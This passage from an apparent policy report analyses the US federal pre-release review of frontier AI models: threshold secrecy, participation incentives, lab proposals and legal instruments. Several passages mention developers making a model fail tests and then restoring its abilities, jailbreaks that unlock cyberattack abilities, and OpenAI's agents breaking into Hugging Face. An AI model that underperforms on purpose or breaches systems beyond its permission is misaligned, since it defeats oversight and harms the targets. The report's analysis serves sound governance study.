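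To help developers plan launches, the agency could publish a separate set of tasks as a practice test and state that a model scoring above a certain level will usually be covered. A rival could also use the test to learn what level of skill concerns the Americans. But it can already read how American models perform, because the UK's AI Security Institute publishes success rates and companies advertise their scores. The extra loss of secrecy seems modest compared with the benefit to developers.

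A secret number also doesn't stay equally secret from everyone. Suppose a developer learns its model's score each time along with a yes or no on coverage, and that the threshold could initially be anywhere between 0 and 100. If the developer can submit versions whose scores fall in the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves the uncertainty:

100 → 50 → 25 → 12.5 → 6.25.

After four submissions it knows the threshold to within about six points, while a newcomer still knows nothing about it. This is the ideal case, because real scores are noisy and developers can't choose them so precisely. Even so, a company that submits models regularly will gradually learn where the threshold is, unlike an occasional entrant.

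If the test items are secret, the most reliable way for a developer to score just below a known threshold is to build a model that really is worse at hacking. The government should welcome that, though some officials may worry about developers aiming for the threshold. It is more worrying if a developer makes the model fail during testing and restores its abilities afterwards. A developer could try this without knowing the threshold, by making the model fail every test, so the agency has to catch it by checking the version that customers receive.

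### Test items

The government should keep current test items secret. Publishing them would do the most harm and help developers the least, because developers need to know what kinds of problems their models will face, not the answers.

Secrecy still has a drawback, because a broken task can stay in the test for years if only the people who wrote it see it. Experts with security clearances who work for neither the NSA nor a developer could inspect the tasks and publish a short statement about their quality. The agency could also release old tasks after it has replaced them and the owners of the affected software have fixed the flaws. Researchers could then check past decisions, though with a delay, and some tasks would remain too dangerous to release.

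### Results for one model

A developer needs the full results for its own model promptly, because it can't repair a weakness that the government won't describe. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak that led to Claude Fable 5's removal from the market. None of the reasons for secrecy justifies keeping a finding from the company that has to fix it, except perhaps when disclosure would expose an intelligence source. Even then, officials could describe the flaw without saying how they learned of it.

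Publishing results more widely would help customers decide how far to trust a model, and would let the next developer see which findings had led officials to ask for a delay. The main danger is publishing too early. If a report reveals that a safeguard fails against a certain kind of prompt, attackers can use that information until the developer fixes the safeguard. Developers may also fear that a blunt public report will cost them sales, or that details of their methods will reach competitors.

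A summary released after the launch and any urgent repairs would avoid most of this. The American and British institutes published their joint findings on OpenAI's o1 by area of risk, so CAISI has done something like it before. For a restricted model, the summary should also give the type of finding that led to the restriction and what the developer did to get the restriction lifted. OpenAI's 13-day preview would then have become a precedent other companies could use.

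### Who gets to read what

Three groups have an interest in the framework. Firms under review want to know what will happen to their models. Other developers want to know whether to expect a review and whether their competitors get better terms. The public, which includes customers, investors and legislators, wants to know whether the government has sensible grounds for its decisions. The August briefing served only the firms officials had invited.

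The best defence of this arrangement is that only a few companies build models capable enough to be covered. Axios' sources thought many firms with less advanced systems would fall outside the framework, and a start-up whose model the NSA will never review doesn't urgently need the rules. But a company needs a usable definition to know that it is outside, and "state-of-the-art" isn't one. A firm below the threshold this year may also be planning a model that will cross it next year.

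The complaint of unequal treatment would remain even if officials briefed every likely participant. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could ask for changes to the draft, so they had a chance to shape rules that later entrants will have to follow. For example, a requirement for a high-security testing environment may cost a large lab almost nothing because it already has one, while a company with 40 employees would have to build it. Participants also see only their own cases. If officials ask one company to wait two weeks and another to wait two months, neither can tell whether the rules required the difference unless it knows the rules and at least the outline of the other's case.

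Offering the framework to every developer but not to the public would be difficult in practice. There is no complete list of AI developers, and one would have to include university groups, volunteers who maintain open models and companies that don't exist yet. An unclassified document that any developer can request will soon be available to everyone. The government could require readers to sign a nondisclosure agreement, but then a small developer that suspected unfair treatment might be unable to discuss the rules with a competitor, a journalist or a member of Congress.

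The layers can have different audiences, however, and a reasonable division would look like this:

| Layer | Firm under review | All developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure and deadlines | Full text | Full text | Full text, without locations or dates for particular models |
| Categories of risk | Full list, with any classified annex for cleared staff | Public list | Public list |
| Form of the threshold | Full description | Full description and practice test | Full description and practice test |
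| Exact threshold | The number, for cleared staff | Approximate level on the practice test | Approximate level on the practice test |
| Test items | Examples only | Examples and retired items | Examples and retired items |
| Results for one model | Full findings, promptly | Summary after release and repairs | Summary after release and repairs |

The columns for all developers and the public are nearly identical, because the public can read anything that is freely available to developers. Firms under review get more, but the extra material concerns their own models and the number they have to meet. A new developer would get the same kind of material when it submitted a model, provided the government helped its staff get clearances.

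The public has reasons to want the framework published apart from fairness between companies. Protect Democracy mentions state legislators who are voting on AI standards without knowing what the federal government already checks. Some open-source developers fear that buyers will prefer closed models that look government-approved, but buyers can't find out what the government examined or whether a model can complete the review with serious problems unfixed. If they could read the procedure, they would see that completing a review doesn't certify that a model is safe.

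## When companies join a voluntary review, and what they ask of it

Executive Order 14409 does not require companies to submit their models for review, so the voluntary programme depends on companies expecting to gain more than they lose. Even a company that has never seen the federal framework has to decide whether to hand over its next model. The expected gain depends on the terms of the review, so companies that had accepted government testing in principle spent the summer of 2026 asking for better terms.

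### A simple model of the decision

The following formula is only an illustration. A developer joins the review if

b + (r_out − r_in) × L > c × D

where

- b is the direct benefit of testing, such as hearing about a hole in the safeguards before an attacker finds it;
- r_out and r_in are the chances that the government later restricts the AI model if the developer stays out of the review or takes part;
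- L is the loss from a restriction;
- c is the cost of one day's delay, and D is the number of days the developer expects the review to add.

As an invented example, suppose L is $100 million, r_out is 10%, r_in is 2%, c is $0.2 million and D is 30. Taking part lowers the chance of a restriction by 8 percentage points, which is worth 0.08 × $100 million = $8 million. The delay costs 30 × $0.2 million = $6 million, so the developer joins even if it learns nothing from the tests.

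If the review gives no assurance, r_in equals r_out and the $8 million falls to zero. The developer then joins only if b is more than $6 million, which is a lot to pay for a list of flaws its own staff might have found.

The developer can have reason to join even without complete assurance. With b at zero, it still joins as long as r_in stays below 4%, or, with r_in at 2%, as long as the delay stays under 40 days. A full 30-day review followed by a 13-day restricted preview, the length of GPT-5.6's, would slightly exceed that limit and cost $8.6 million. But D includes only the days the review adds, so a 30-day review might delay the launch by only a weekend if government testers work while the developer's own staff are still attacking the safeguards.

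### Evidence on opting in and out

Anthropic let the government test Claude Fable 5 before launch, and the Commerce Department forced the model off the market three days after launch. So r_in, the chance that a reviewed model is restricted, is above zero, but one case is weak evidence of its size. If officials had reviewed five comparable models, the probability of exactly one restriction would be about 9% with an r_in of 2% and 33% with an r_in of 10%, so the result would favour the higher figure. If they had reviewed 40, the probabilities would be 36% and 7%, favouring the lower figure. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May but did not disclose how many involved unreleased frontier models, so a developer can't do this calculation properly.

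Some of r_in would remain under any rules. Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak after Fable 5's pre-launch testing, and no test can rule out later discoveries. Officials could still tell developers in advance how they will treat a jailbreak found after they have reviewed a model.

A firm that officials have not briefed is worse off because it has to guess D and has no particular reason to think r_in is lower than r_out. Semafor reported in August that people in the industry worried such firms would stay out because they knew too little about the framework. That worry fits the formula, but it was a prediction, and Semafor named no company that had refused to join.

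Yet five leading American labs had signed testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026. The formula can explain this too, because CAISI claimed no power to hold back a release, so D was close to zero, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both described useful findings from earlier tests. Companies in that position should join even without any assurance. Three lobbyists similarly said in Politico's *White House’s ‘lack of organization’ has AI lobbyists fretting* (2026) that they were fine with the government examining new models if the process was voluntary and CAISI ran it.

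The five agreements are therefore poor evidence about the federal framework, which came three months later and involves more agencies and up to 30 days of access. The direct benefit may also have shrunk since May, because CAISI no longer publishes its evaluations, so a good result does less to reassure customers. OpenAI evidently still saw some value in the centre, because it asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

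### How fear raises participation

The government can persuade a company to join by making review safer or by making it more dangerous to stay out. The table uses the same invented figures, with b set to zero.

| | r_out | r_in | Expected cost of staying out | Expected cost of joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review gives assurance | 10% | 2% | $10 million | $8 million | Joins |
| Review gives no assurance | 10% | 10% | $10 million | $16 million | Stays out |
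| No assurance, and officials punish firms that stay out | 20% | 10% | $20 million | $16 million | Joins |

High participation does not prove that the terms are good. Companies join in both the first and third cases, so an official who counted signatures could not tell the two apart. But the company in the first case gains $2 million by joining, while the threat in the third case leaves the company $6 million worse off than before.

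r_out can rise without any threat from officials, because companies see how the government has treated others. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, effectively blacklisting it, and that by May the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the designation. Anthropic had a 2024 agreement with the testing centre, so the Pentagon was not punishing it for avoiding a review. Still, another developer could see that government business depends on goodwill. The Fable 5 directive showed that the government could also use export controls.

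Two think tanks with different politics concluded that the programme was not really voluntary. The liberal Center for American Progress called it voluntary "in name only" after the export controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary published the day OpenAI began its restricted preview, describes the result as a "de facto involuntary" preapproval regime. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks had given the president a similar warning in May, after first indicating that he would not oppose voluntary testing.

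Fear of restriction also affects what companies tell the government. Suppose a lab gets a worrying result in its own tests a week before launch. Officials could help explain the result, but hearing about it might make them 5 percentage points more likely to restrict the model. If a restriction would cost the lab $100 million, the lab gains by volunteering the result only if the help is worth more than $5 million. A rule that officials will not restrict a model over a flaw the developer has reported and fixed would remove most of that expected cost.

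Companies' comments on policy show signs of this caution. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, reports that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. An adviser who works with major labs said the labs seemed to be "walking on eggshells". A senior AI executive would complain of "a de facto European-style licensing regime" only anonymously, according to The Next Web (2026), which draws on the same reporting.

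This is evidence that companies hold back complaints, but no public evidence shows that any lab has hidden a test result from CAISI. Some complaints were also made openly, as when Anthropic and OpenAI both objected publicly in June. Pressure can even increase disclosure of the things officials know to ask for. After the directive, Anthropic promised earlier access to important models and quick reports of significant jailbreaks. Companies are more likely to withhold information that officials don't know to request, such as a researcher's doubts about a test that the model passed.

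### Small and open-model developers

Some costs of a review don't depend on the company's size. A developer one-twentieth the size of the one in the first example would have an L of $5 million and a c of $10,000 a day. With the same probabilities, assurance would be worth $400,000 and the delay would cost $300,000, so it should join. But if both companies also had to spend $500,000 on a secure testing environment, lawyers and security clearances, the large company would still come out $1.5 million ahead, while the small one would lose $400,000. The gap would be wider if the large company already had a secure testing environment.

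An uncertain delay is also harder on a small company. If a review takes 15 days in four cases out of five and 90 days in the fifth, the average is 30 days and the formula gives the same answer as before. But a start-up with enough cash for two months would run out of money before a 90-day review ended. It might prefer a fixed 40-day review, even though that is longer than the 30-day average.

Developers of open-weight models have different reasons to join. According to Axios, the framework does not restrict open models after release, and a government could not recall copies that people have already downloaded. If that clause holds, these developers face little risk of later restriction, so the assurance term is close to zero. They would join mainly for b, which for them includes making their models look as trustworthy as reviewed closed models.

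Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The three large labs that commented on the draft sent their edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026).

Advocacy groups have made much of the public argument on behalf of small developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the White House to disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details", though it accepts that officials may need to withhold parts for national security. The signatories also warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to govern it.

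On the day the president signed the order, Kristian Stout welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that classified benchmarks could turn the review into gatekeeping that favours incumbents (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, International Center for Law & Economics, 2026).

### What the large labs ask for

In June, OpenAI asked for a federal framework and a stronger CAISI in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). It went further on September 9, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he asked for common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, and shared measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development.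 He wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December.

The rules would apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable systems. Lehane would exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. He also opposed using safety rules to restrict open weights. Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports state laws and wants labs to set common standards themselves, with or without the government.

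NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes OpenAI's call for regulation as a reversal, because the company had resisted regulation and lobbied against some of the California bills it now endorses. OpenAI attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. Its agents had also broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so it needed to repair its reputation.

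Lehane describes alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a check that OpenAI introduced for its own model Astra before wider use inside the company. He did not ask Congress to impose them on everyone, although The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment among the requests.

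Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress that is more specific about stopping a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

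The draft seems to reflect the Fable 5 episode. Under it, instead of sending a letter, officials would have had to persuade a judge that the Amazon jailbreak created a near-term risk on that scale. They might have succeeded by showing that the jailbreak unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, but evidence of a few minor bugs would not have been enough.

Anthropic's June framework, on which the bill builds, also makes coverage easy to predict. It covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A company's finance department can check these thresholds without access to a classified benchmark. Americans for Responsible Innovation had likewise advised officials, in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), to select developers for review instead of individual models.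 The group reasoned that a system's abilities now come from the underlying model, the computing power it uses and its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. The drawback is that a small lab would not be covered, however capable and dangerous its model was.

### Trade associations and investors

Trade associations have mostly asked for a regular procedure. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process". He did not want releases to depend on ad hoc decisions and one-off licences. In the National Artificial Intelligence Association's *Response to WH Executive Order* (2026), chief executive Caleb Max said any framework must protect intellectual property and work for companies of all sizes. He also wanted Congress to replace the patchwork of state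 AI laws with one federal standard, which publishing the framework would not achieve.

Investors care about the same quantities as the formula, especially L and D, though this is an inference from their interests, since they have played little visible part in the debate. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. A company that does so has to describe the serious risks to its business, and it would find a published 30-day review much easier to describe than the chance that an official will request a delay of unknown length for reasons not yet decided.

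Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, warned in June that the restrictions would soon hurt companies' "bottom lines". He called the approvals "almost vibes-based" and spoke of a near-complete moratorium on new releases. The moratorium claim proved too pessimistic, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both on general sale by July 9.

### Published terms or a statute

Almost everyone in this debate wants the government to explain its rules, but they disagree over whether the rules should be binding law. In mid-June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described company-by-company interventions with few published standards. In August, five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, complained of an "unpredictable approach". In November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Canada's Cohere endorsed an international declaration asking governments for legal frameworks that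 give AI companies "certainty", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, signed the September coalition letter. Its analyst Adam Thierer told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's policy, through a "de facto licensing regime" run behind closed doors. For a critic like Thierer, publishing the criteria is a way to keep the programme voluntary, because a company can then refuse any request the criteria don't cover.

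On a separate issue, R Street Institute's January *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* does ask Congress for a temporary law that overrides some state rules. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, largely welcomes the accord that companies signed with the White House in September as a path to self-regulation.

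One argument for a statute is that it can bind companies that don't want to take part. Just Security argues that a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", a serious weakness if that developer has the most dangerous model. A statute can also bind the government. Executive Order 14409 leaves export-control powers untouched, so even a perfectly clear framework would not have stopped the Fable 5 directive. Anthropic's bill would have stopped it by taking away the government's other routes.

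A president can also change an order quickly. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount how a few last-minute calls stopped the May version. Developers who had planned around it would have had to start again.

Opponents of a statute argue that Congress moves more slowly than the technology, so a threshold that legislators choose this year may be obsolete before anyone enforces it. A law could also turn an occasional, improvised delay into a routine one for every frontier model. And Congress may not pass a statute at all. Tam notes in *United States*, a summary from late November, that several bipartisan proposals included audits, pre-release evaluations and powers to shut down dangerous systems, but that none had become law.

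Publishing the framework would not settle this dispute, and the signatories of the September letter did not need to settle it before signing. R Street and Americans for Prosperity signed alongside Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. The letter mentions that Congress needs the framework as it works to "codify guardrails", but its only request is for publication. The White House could grant that request quickly, whereas only Congress can grant what OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for.

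### Whether companies want tests they can easily pass

A company that asks for clear rules may want lenient ones. In the formula, the best review for a developer is quick, passes every model, and is treated as final by officials. It would reduce r_in to zero and be worth $10 million to the developer, but the public would learn nothing from it. NDTV reported that critics close to the White House also suspect the labs of seeking rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors.

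Some details of the proposals support the suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's June blueprint, points out that the evaluator proposed in the blueprint cannot block a deployment. In his September statement, Lehane asks governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but does not specify who could order a company to do so. Anthropic's bill does give someone that power, but sets a high bar for using it. Baker Botts observes that no incident the labs had recently disclosed caused anything like $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The bar could still be met, because a near-term risk can exist before any damage occurs, but officials could rarely use the power.

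The best reply is that a review can be predictable without being lenient. Whether a garage requires 1.6 millimetres of tread or 3, the driver can measure the tyres beforehand. The formula also leaves room for a demanding test. Suppose one model in five fails and its developer needs another 30 days to repair it. The expected delay rises from 30 days to 36 and its cost from $6 million to $7.2 million, which is still less than the $8 million that assurance is worth. With these figures, up to a third of models could fail before companies stopped joining, provided that passing protected them afterwards.

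Keeping the criteria secret does not prevent lenient tests either. Three large labs sent edits to the unpublished framework, and outsiders cannot tell whether those edits weakened it. If the criteria were public, a critic could compare the draft with the final text and object to a pass mark that every current model already meets.

OpenAI has also asked for some rules that it would find unpleasant. Lehane supports requiring companies to notify an organisation promptly if their models get past its security without permission and reach protected systems. OpenAI's own agents did this to Hugging Face in July. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI risks little by endorsing a bill that may never pass. Nobody can check OpenAI's sincerity until Congress votes, but the administration could set a strict test in the existing voluntary programme and see which companies still submit their models.

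## How an agency can commit itself without a new statute

Congress had passed none of the bills on frontier models by late November 2026, but an agency can limit its own discretion without a statute. Magill (2009) points out in *Agency Self-Regulation* that American agencies do this all the time, for instance by adopting enforcement guidelines or offering hearings that no law requires. They do it partly to get outsiders to rely on them. A developer will schedule a launch around a 30-day review only if it expects the agency to finish in 30 days, so the promise is worth less if the next official can ignore it.

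### Five instruments

The table lists the main options, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Instrument | Who makes it, and how | Who can enforce it | Who can change or revoke it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy statement or guidance | The agency writes and posts it | The agency's leaders; courts only sometimes | The agency, within days |
| Uniform agreement with developers | Agencies and companies sign the same text | The parties, as far as the text provides remedies | Both sides can change it; either can usually leave after giving notice |
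| Amended executive order | The president signs it | The president | The president, in a day |
| Advisory opinion on a planned release | The agency answers a developer's written question | The developer, to a limited extent | The agency, for future conduct |
| Regulation under an existing power | The agency proposes a text, takes comments and publishes a final version with reasons | Affected companies, usually in court | The agency, through a new rulemaking that usually takes months; also Congress or a court |

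Guidance is the easiest option for an agency. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that take serious actions nobody told them to take, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The agencies also defined their main term, "control incident", and distinguished it from an ordinary cyberattack. They could presumably publish a definition of "state-of-the-art" too, which developers still lack.

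A uniform agreement would give a newcomer the same terms as OpenAI. Ropes & Gray noted that Executive Order 14409 leaves the details of intellectual-property protection to negotiation, which favours companies with experienced lawyers. Agencies could make the agreement an enforceable contract, which the 2024 memoranda were not. But a developer that sued would be more likely to get money than permission to release its model, and American courts are reluctant to read a contract as giving up the government's power to regulate.

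The White House accord of September 2026 shows that companies will sign a common text. Six accepted the same one-page document, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). However, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism in it, and the four layers of controls it lists are all duties of the companies. To make reviews predictable, an agreement would have to list duties of the government.

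An executive order can quickly direct many agencies at once. On September 29, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Federal Register published it three days later, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). An amendment to Executive Order 14409 could require agencies to publish the federal framework, name the official who decides on a release, and limit when the Commerce Secretary may use export controls against a model.

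Developers could not sue if officials ignored the amendment. Magill notes that courts generally don't enforce commands in executive orders, and section 5(c) of the White House text rules out any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. Deleting section 5(c) would remove the disclaimer but might not persuade a court to enforce the rest. A new president can also revoke an order immediately. In January 2007 President Bush required agencies across the government to take comments on their guidance, and President Obama revoked that order two years later, within days of taking office.

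An advisory opinion covers only one planned release. The developer describes its model, safeguards and customers, and the agency explains in writing how it would apply its rules to them. A developer that relied on the answer in good faith would have a decent argument against punishment for what it had already done, but a weaker one against a new restriction. The opinion would stop being useful if the model changed. Opinions given to other companies offer even less protection, and BIS's published opinions on cloud software did not stop it from restricting Claude Fable 5.

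Regulations bind an agency most firmly, but it can write them only where it already has power. CAISI has no power over model releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Executive Order 14409 as continuing an approach based on voluntary evaluations and existing authorities. BIS has power over exports, so it could adopt a regulation on when it will require a licence for a model already on sale. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* contrasts this kind of public process, in which affected companies can comment, with policy that emerges through enforcement.

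### The Accardi principle

Under the Accardi principle, American courts can make an agency follow its own rules. The principle is named after a 1954 Supreme Court case about a man facing deportation. The Attorney General's regulations left certain deportation decisions to the Board of Immigration Appeals. The Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the Board's decision while those regulations were in force.

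The same reasoning could protect a safety review from political pressure. Suppose a Commerce Department regulation let BIS restrict a model on sale only after CAISI's director had found in writing that the model met a published criterion. The Commerce Secretary outranks the director, but he could not lawfully dictate the finding or skip it without first repealing the regulation. When a Secretary wanted to exceed a limit on insured mortgages, the Department of Justice similarly advised him to amend the rule first.

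Most courts also enforce the deadlines that agencies set for themselves in regulations, according to Mastrodimos (2023). An agency's rule can also allow courts to review a decision they would otherwise decline to review. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed to review the Interior Department's refusal to recognise an Indian tribe, which would normally be a political question, because the department had published criteria that a court could apply.

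Developers cannot count on the principle for less formal documents. *Rules of Procedure and Practice in Agency Adjudication*, from ACUS, the federal body that studies agency procedure, explains that codified procedural rules generally bind an agency, while guidance often does not. Gray (2014) found that appeals courts have split over the Social Security Administration's hearings manual. Two refuse to enforce it, while another sends a case back if a breach harmed the claimant. In *Ameira Corp. v. Veneman* (2004), a court declined to treat an agency handbook as a regulation with the force of law. But an appeals court held in *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration* that the principle extends beyond formal regulations. A developer that relied on the federal framework, even a published one, could not be sure that a court would enforce it.

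Courts usually excuse an agency's small breaches of its own rules. Since 1970 the Supreme Court has let agencies relax rules that exist only for the orderly conduct of business, unless someone suffers substantial harm. A court would be unlikely to overturn a review just because the agency sent its findings a day late.

The Export Control Reform Act is a more serious difficulty because it exempts BIS's decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Some decisions of the appeals court in Washington suggest that an agency's own rules cannot reopen review that a statute has closed. Constitutional challenges remain possible, so a developer's chances may depend on the legal source of the Accardi principle. The Supreme Court has hinted at three different theories of that source, according to *The Accardi Principle* (Merrill, 2006). In *Wilkinson v. Legal Services Corp* (1998), a trial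 court traced the principle to constitutional due process, which would help a developer, but added that not every breach of an agency's rules violates the Constitution. BIS officials would have to obey a BIS regulation, but a developer might struggle to enforce it in court.

### Proposals and the instruments they need

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes to how Executive Order 14409 works. First, the Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) to check the government's evaluation standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* describes these centres as organisations that have long-term relationships with the agencies sponsoring them and supply expertise the government can't easily get elsewhere. Candidates for the role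 include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a national security centre run by MITRE. They already have secure facilities, and they don't depend on developers for money because their outside work is limited. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The Defense Department could probably hire the assessors under its existing contracts, but the NSA director would remain free to ignore them. The president could change that by amending section 3(a) to require the director to answer their report in writing. Because the Defense Department would appoint the centres and also includes the NSA, the centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. Another of the Federation's proposals, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would create a new centre for the Commerce Department. That centre would avoid this problem but need new funding.

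The Federation's other change would have NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A water utility could learn from guidance whether it had a chance of qualifying, but guidance would not stop an official from admitting a favoured company that failed to meet the criteria. To prevent that, the agencies would have to promise in an agreement or a regulation to choose only organisations that qualify.

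The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) covers restrictions on models already in use. It recommends that the Commerce Department publish criteria that distinguish a fixable bug from a national-security emergency, along with a notice period and an appeals process. BIS would act only on a written finding from CAISI. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence.

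The Atlantic Council thinks the department could publish the criteria immediately but leaves the other safeguards to Congress, because officials can easily undo executive measures. A statute would last longer, but BIS could adopt the requirement for a CAISI finding and the 30-day expiry by regulation, and it could put an expiry date in its next letter without changing any rule.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on November 10 that would make reviews compulsory. The government would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Compulsory reviews need an act of Congress, but agencies running a voluntary review could adopt the same default in guidance and treat a missed deadline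 as no objection.

### A 30-day protocol

A hypothetical protocol shows how these pieces could work together. It uses the earlier coverage rule, under which a model is covered if it succeeds in at least 60 of 100 runs on a named cyber range. Under its decision criterion, officials may ask for a restriction if a jailbreak lets the model complete at least 5 of 50 secret cyber tasks that no widely available model can complete.

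1. On day 0, the developer submits the version it plans to give its trusted partners, along with its own test results. The agency has two days to point out anything missing.
2. By day 4, the agency tells the developer whether the model is covered. If it isn't, the review ends.
3. By day 18, the agency sends draft findings, with the evidence for each and the criterion it relates to.
4. By day 23, the developer replies. It can dispute a finding, offer a repair or suggest a milder restriction.
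5. By day 30, the agency sends a reasoned letter. The letter states either that the agency has no objection or which restriction it wants, why, and what would end it. If no letter arrives, the developer can go ahead.
6. A restriction lapses 30 days after the letter unless the agency renews it in writing with new evidence.

Day 30 is the planned date for giving trusted partners access, so the agencies could adopt this timetable without amending the order.

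Suppose a developer submits a model to the agency and wants to put it on general sale on day 44. The model succeeds in 71 of 100 runs, so the agency tells the developer on day 4 that the model is covered. The draft findings describe a jailbreak that let the model complete 9 secret tasks that no rival model could. The developer replies that the testers gave the rival models fewer tools. The agency repeats the comparison with equal tools, and a rival completes 4 of the 9. The other 5 tasks, which still only the developer's model can complete, are just enough to justify a restriction.

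The developer has also offered a filter that blocks the jailbreak, but it needs until day 39 to finish the work. In its day 30 letter, the agency therefore does not object to access for trusted partners but asks the developer to hold back the general release until testers have checked the filter. The testers approve the filter on day 46, and the model goes on sale two days late.

If the testers had approved the filter and then forgotten about the restriction, the restriction would have lapsed on day 60. Without an expiry date, an unnecessary restriction lasts until somebody lifts it. If the chance of that is 50% each month, the average wait is two months.

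The protocol sets each party's duties and deadlines, but the restriction in this example depended on a single task. With more time, the rival might have completed a fifth task, and the agency would have had no grounds to ask for a delay. Someone still has to judge how much effort to put into testing the rival. The testers also have to judge whether the filter is good enough and how many harmless requests it should be allowed to block.

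### A jailbreak report after release

Thirty days is too long to wait when a report concerns a model already on sale, so the invented protocol has an emergency track, which the developer accepts in its agreement with the government. If officials ask in writing and enclose the evidence, the developer will switch off the affected function for up to 72 hours. In return, the government won't use export controls during that time unless the developer refuses the request.

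At 4 p.m. on a Friday, a trusted partner reports a prompt that made the model write a working exploit. Officials send both to the developer, which blocks all cybersecurity requests by 6 p.m. but leaves the rest of the model available. Testers spend the weekend trying the technique on the 50 secret tasks. They find 2 that the model completes and its rivals can't, so the pause ends by 6 p.m. on Monday. If they had found 8 such tasks, the agency could have sent a reasoned letter asking for a restriction of up to 30 days.

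This track would have prevented the dispute over whether officials asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5. The Atlantic Council notes that a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Under the protocol, officials would have made the request in writing, and Anthropic would have either complied or refused.

Officials would still have to decide on the Friday afternoon whether the report was credible. The protocol would also need an exception for a single very dangerous output, like the one in Anthropic's draft severity scale. Developers would probably dislike this exception because officials could interpret it broadly enough to cover almost anything.

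### Whether developers could believe the promise

A developer could follow this protocol exactly and still receive a letter from BIS. Magill explains that agencies are bad at making credible commitments because they can change their own rules and because the president, Congress and the courts can all overrule them. Several departments also hold separate powers over AI developers. BIS controls exports, and the Pentagon can label a company a supply-chain risk. Harvard Law Review considers whether the Treasury could restrict a model under its sanctions powers, though it thinks the legal basis would be even shakier than the Fable 5 directive's. Section 5(a) of Executive Order 14409 leaves all of these powers intact.

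They also affect how a company interprets a voluntary request. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that before issuing the directive, the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. If this is accurate, Anthropic turned down a request and then received an order.

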